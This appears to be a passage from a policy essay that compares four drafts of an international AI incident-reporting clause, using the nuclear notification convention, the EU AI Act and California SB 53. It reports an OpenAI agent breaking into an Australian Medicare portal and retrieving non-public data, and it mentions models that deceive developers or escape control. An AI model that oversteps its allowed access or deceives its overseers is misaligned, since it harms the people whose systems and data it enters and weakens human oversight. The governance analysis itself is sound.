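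The gain in clarity from removing ethics language is easier to see than the loss. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring before they start and state what they leave out. Laboratories in Nairobi and London could follow those instructions and compare results, which they could not do with an instruction to make AI trustworthy. But the network also acknowledges that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they wanted to know. A commitment limited to measurable acts carries the same risk.

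### Whether other law covers what was dropped

Removing a subject from a safety text matters less if other rules already deal with it. Kyle told parliament that his department addressed bias "in other places", and named its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination. A minister can close these programmes, so Britain's Equality Act of 2010 is a better example of such a rule. It prohibits discrimination by employers, services and public bodies, whatever software they use.

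In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken their equality duty by never properly checking whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The law covered the problem without any AI-specific text, but the police could not have checked the training data because the manufacturer had kept the details confidential. A government institute with access to models before release is one of the few bodies that could supply this kind of evidence, and the British one no longer focuses on bias.

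In the United States, domestic law against discrimination has become weaker. Federal statutes still prohibit discrimination in hiring, and a federal court in California has let job applicants sue Workday, whose software screens applications. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. Many complaints about AI rest on unequal results, because a model has no intent to prove. A negotiator who drops fairness from an AI agreement because domestic law covers it is relying on the same governments that wanted the word removed.

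Benefit-sharing has the least protection in other law. No treaty obliges the countries with the most computing power to share it with those that have almost none, so if negotiators delete a promise to share from an AI text, no existing law replaces it. The deleted promises were voluntary and vague, so restoring them would change little. A government that wants access to computing power could instead ask for a stated number of hours a year on another country's machines, which would also be easier to defend in a text limited to measurable acts.

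## One incident-reporting duty drafted four ways

The four approaches are easier to compare in drafts of a single clause. Suppose several governments want to promise to tell one another about serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed on a channel for this in September 2026 without defining "incident". A wider agreement would have to settle whether to define the term and whether breaches of rights count. Negotiators could copy wording from a nuclear treaty, a European law and a California law.

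### The nuclear convention's open threshold

On 28 April 1986, a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactivity from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). A party must "forthwith notify" the states at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Convention does not define that phrase or set a threshold radiation dose for it.

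The drafters had practical reasons not to set a numerical threshold. Experts wrote the draft in about four weeks that summer, and European governments would have struggled to agree on one number because they had just set very different limits for radioactivity in milk and vegetables. A threshold could also delay a warning, because engineers often don't know in the first hours how much has escaped. The drafters wrote "could be", which requires notice before anyone has measured the harm.

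Most of the surrounding text is exact. It lists six kinds of facility and activity. It also lists eight items of information, from the location of the accident to the weather, that the notifying state must supply if it has them. Each party must name a contact point that is always available. The ambiguity therefore affects how serious an accident must be before a government has to report it, but not what the government sends or to whom.

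The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the treaty, four of them international organisations. The treaty's record is mixed. Japan began informing the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. But in autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and no government admitted releasing it. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source. Levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a government that knew it was responsible could have argued that it owed no notice.

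Officials have since added a numerical reporting threshold outside the Convention. The IAEA runs a seven-level scale of nuclear events, introduced in 1990, and asks participating countries to report anything at level 2 or above. Specialists can revise the scale's manual without renegotiating the Convention.

AI negotiators could copy this arrangement, but they would lose the safeguard of independent detection. Sweden detected Chernobyl with its own instruments, whereas a government may never notice that an AI agent has entered its network. It would depend much more on how another state interprets the word "serious". The Convention also offers a small benefit to states without nuclear industries. If such a state borders a non-member with a nuclear programme, it can ask the IAEA to look into a radiation monitoring system for it. An AI agreement could similarly offer help with detecting intrusions,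 which would give countries without AI developers a specific reason to sign.

### "Serious" in Europe and "critical" in California

The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes, one of which is a breach of rights. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" and does not mention rights.

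| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | "death or bodily injury" after a loss of control or the theft of a model; or a catastrophe |
| Harm to property and services | "serious harm to property or the environment"; "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | More than $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
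| Breach of rights | "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Not covered |
| Danger before any harm | Not covered | A model that deceives its developer to get around controls |
| Systems | High-risk systems | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

The European wording on rights is less open to interpretation than a word like "ethical", because it refers to existing legal duties. But a treaty could not copy it directly, since most countries are outside the EU. Its drafters would have to refer to international human rights law instead, and states have accepted different parts of that law. Many other terms in the European definition are vague or undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

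Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The reporting template sets deadlines by type of harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for a breach of fundamental rights. So European officials treat a rights breach as a serious harm, but a less urgent one than the other three.

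California defines a catastrophe narrowly, as an incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. According to the California State Assembly, a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that late amendments restricted some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The clause on deceptive models, however, requires a report before anyone has suffered harm. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

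### Four sample clauses

The four clauses below are hypothetical examples. Each begins: "Each Party shall notify the other Parties within 72 hours of learning of a serious AI incident involving a system that anyone under its jurisdiction develops or operates." Each also excludes military and intelligence operations, much as SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The clauses differ in their definitions of a serious AI incident.

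| Version | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Undefined term | No definition. |
| Core text plus optional protocol | Core: "A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes death or serious injury, or enters or disrupts a computer system without permission." Protocol: "Parties to this Protocol shall also notify one another when an AI system causes a breach of human rights obligations." |
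| Measured threshold | "A serious AI incident is one in which a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage." |
| Definition that includes rights | "A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes death or serious injury, enters or disrupts a computer system without permission, or causes a breach of human rights obligations." |

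The core text and its protocol together cover the same events as the definition that includes rights, so any difference in their results comes from splitting the text.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare and reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

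Because the term is undefined, the United States and Australia could each defend a different view of whether the incident had to be reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told a press conference that the direct implications were "minor" and that the incident was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). American officials could quote "minor" to justify saying nothing, while Australian officials could quote "completely unacceptable" to demand notice. The United States would decide first, because OpenAI is an American company and Australia did not know about the intrusion.

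OpenAI has also resisted the word "incident", saying that notifying an organisation about unexpected model behaviour does not mean there was a security incident (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). A government that wanted to protect its companies could take the same position.

The core text and the definition that includes rights both require notice, because the agent entered a government computer system without permission. Other cases are harder. Transluce, a research lab quoted in the same report, says other agents broke the usage policies of American government websites. Officials would have to decide whether breaking a website's rules counts as entering it "without permission", and a broad answer could overwhelm governments with trivial reports.

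The measured threshold requires nothing here. Nobody died, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

Even the clauses that require notice would not have produced a fast warning. A government can report only what it knows, so it needs a domestic law that makes developers report to it first. If American law had given OpenAI 15 days from discovery, as California's SB 53 does for critical safety incidents, the US government would have known by 27 August and the Australian government by 30 August. 30 August is eleven days before OpenAI's email but 72 days after the intrusion. SB 53 itself would probably not have helped, because the intrusion injured nobody. The law also directs reports to a state emergency office, which "may" pass them to the federal government but has no duty to tell a foreign one.

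The Australian government caused further delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the message nine days after OpenAI sent it. A contact point like the one in the nuclear convention could have prevented much of that delay, and governments can set one up without agreeing on any value-laden term.

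### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to select claims for checking, and the model came to treat lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority found in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

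A duty to report "serious AI incidents" that left the term undefined would probably not have led the Netherlands to notify anyone. Officials could have argued that the harm stayed within the country and that people, not software, had ordered the repayments. That argument would have had some merit, since a harsh law and years of deferential court rulings also contributed to the injustice.

The measured threshold fails because the risk model needed only a tiny fraction of the computing power the clause requires. The clause therefore excludes the model however much damage it did. The losses could well exceed $1 billion, since the Dutch government expects compensation to cost billions of euros.

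Under the definition that includes rights, the Netherlands would owe notice, though it is hard to say when the 72 hours would begin. The agency that ran the model also broke the law, and it was slow to admit this. If the clock started with the regulator's finding in July 2020, other governments would have learned of the incident roughly seven years after the model came into use. The optional protocol would require the same notice at the same time if the Netherlands had joined it. The Netherlands would probably join, because EU law already treats breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents.

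Other states would also use this notice differently. Welfare agencies with similar models could have checked whether nationality was affecting their own decisions. Nobody abroad had to shut down a network or protect a hospital, so these agencies needed a careful account of the cause more than an alert within three days. The parties to a separate protocol could set a longer deadline and ask for more detail, which is a practical reason to have one, apart from anyone's objection to the words "human rights".

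### A cyberattack that uses a smaller model

Suppose a company in the United States trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Criminals use it to find flaws in the software of hospitals and banks in another country, and the resulting attack causes $2 billion in damage but kills nobody.

The core text and the definition that includes rights both require the United States to notify the others. An undefined term almost certainly does too, because it would be hard to argue that damage on this scale is not serious. The measured threshold does not. The damage is twice the required amount, but the model took only half the required computing power:

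5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.5

If the drafters had used the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, this model would exceed it fivefold and the United States would have to give notice. Whether the attack must be reported therefore depends on which law the drafters copied. As training methods improve, more models with dangerous abilities will fall below either threshold.

SB 53 would not require the developer to report the attack, for at least two reasons. The model falls below the law's computing-power threshold, and California describes reports about such models as "encouraged, but not required". The law also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophe only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight", and in this example criminals were directing it. An international drafter who copied California's definition without noticing that condition could leave out most attacks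 in which people use AI as a tool.

The victims would already know about the attack, but they might not know that an AI model was involved, how the criminals used it or whether the developer had closed the criminals' accounts. A list of required information, like the one in the nuclear convention, would matter more to them than the definition.

### Who owes notice and who would refuse

| Version | Medicare portal | Dutch benefits | Cyberattack | Who decides | Probable refusal |
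|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | Disputed | Probably not | Almost certainly | The notifying government | Nobody, though Australia might ask for more |
| Core text plus optional protocol | Yes | If the Netherlands joins the protocol | Yes | The notifying government; for the protocol, also its regulators and courts | The United States, but only the protocol |
| Measured threshold | No | No | No | Whoever counts the operations and estimates the damage | Australia |
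| Definition that includes rights | Yes | Yes, once someone establishes the breach | Yes | The notifying government, its regulators and courts | The United States and probably China |

The refusals are predictions. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), Australia plans to make AI breach reporting mandatory and create a regulator, so its government would struggle to defend a treaty that would not have covered the breach that prompted those plans. China has accepted human rights wording in voluntary declarations, but a duty to report its own breaches to foreign governments would be far more demanding. The current US administration resists having international bodies apply human rights to AI, and would probably object to the same duty.

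The core text with an optional protocol does best on these three cases. It produces both cybersecurity notices without requiring the United States to accept the wording on rights, much as the United States could join the Budapest convention without its protocol on racism. However, notices about rights would circulate only among states that volunteer to send them. The definition that includes rights, as written, covers slightly more, but it would produce no notice about either American model if the United States stayed out.

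The threshold did poorly partly because of the numbers chosen. A clause with no compute limit and a trigger of $100 million in damage would have covered the hypothetical cyberattack and possibly the Dutch case. It would still have missed the Medicare portal, where the warning was valuable because the harm had been small.

### Drafting devices and their costs

A list of examples can make an undefined term more useful. The review that followed the Medicare breach recommended that Australia consider mandatory reports "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes a similar formula that the EU uses to describe systemic risks. If a treaty named unauthorised entry into a government system as an example, Washington could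 no longer easily dismiss the Medicare breach as minor. But lawyers tend to read a general term in the light of the examples beside it. If every example is a cyberattack or a weapon, a biased benefits model would seem to fall outside the term. States that care about rights would therefore push to add an example that covers it, and the original dispute would resume over that one entry.

Another option is to set a review date, for example with the sentence "The Parties shall review this definition every two years." The reviewers could use criteria from California's yearly review, which include whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A review also gives opponents a regular chance to weaken the text, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed. The parties can limit that risk by agreeing that the old definition stays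 in force until they adopt a new one, although an outdated definition could then survive for years.

A "without prejudice" clause states what an agreement leaves unchanged. Article 10 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* protects the parties' rights and obligations under other treaties. An AI version could read: "Nothing in this agreement limits obligations under human rights law, and a notice is not an admission of fault." The first half reassures states that want rights in the text, but it adds no protection where a government has not accepted such obligations. The second half should make companies and governments more willing to report. Australia would want to limit the second half so that it did not shield companies from prosecution, because its review also proposed a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

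Negotiators must also decide what happens when two governments disagree about whether notice was due. The nuclear convention lets either side take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of failed talks. A state can opt out of this when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The opt-out makes joining easier for governments that distrust international courts, but then nobody can compel those governments to defend a failure to notify. A year is also far too long to wait when an attack is still under way.

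Finally, drafters can put lists and numbers in a technical annex that is easier to amend than the agreement itself. The nuclear convention keeps its list of facilities in the main text, so adding a new kind would take a two-thirds majority of all parties, followed by a protocol that binds only the states that accept it. An AI agreement could instead provide that "changes to the Annex take effect after 90 days for every Party that has not objected". Engineers could then lower a compute threshold or add a type of incident without a new round of ratifications. But a government that objects keeps its old duties, so states' duties to one another would gradually diverge. If the United States or China objected, the new threshold would not apply to many of the developers it was written for. Removing the right to object would prevent this, but either country might then refuse to join.
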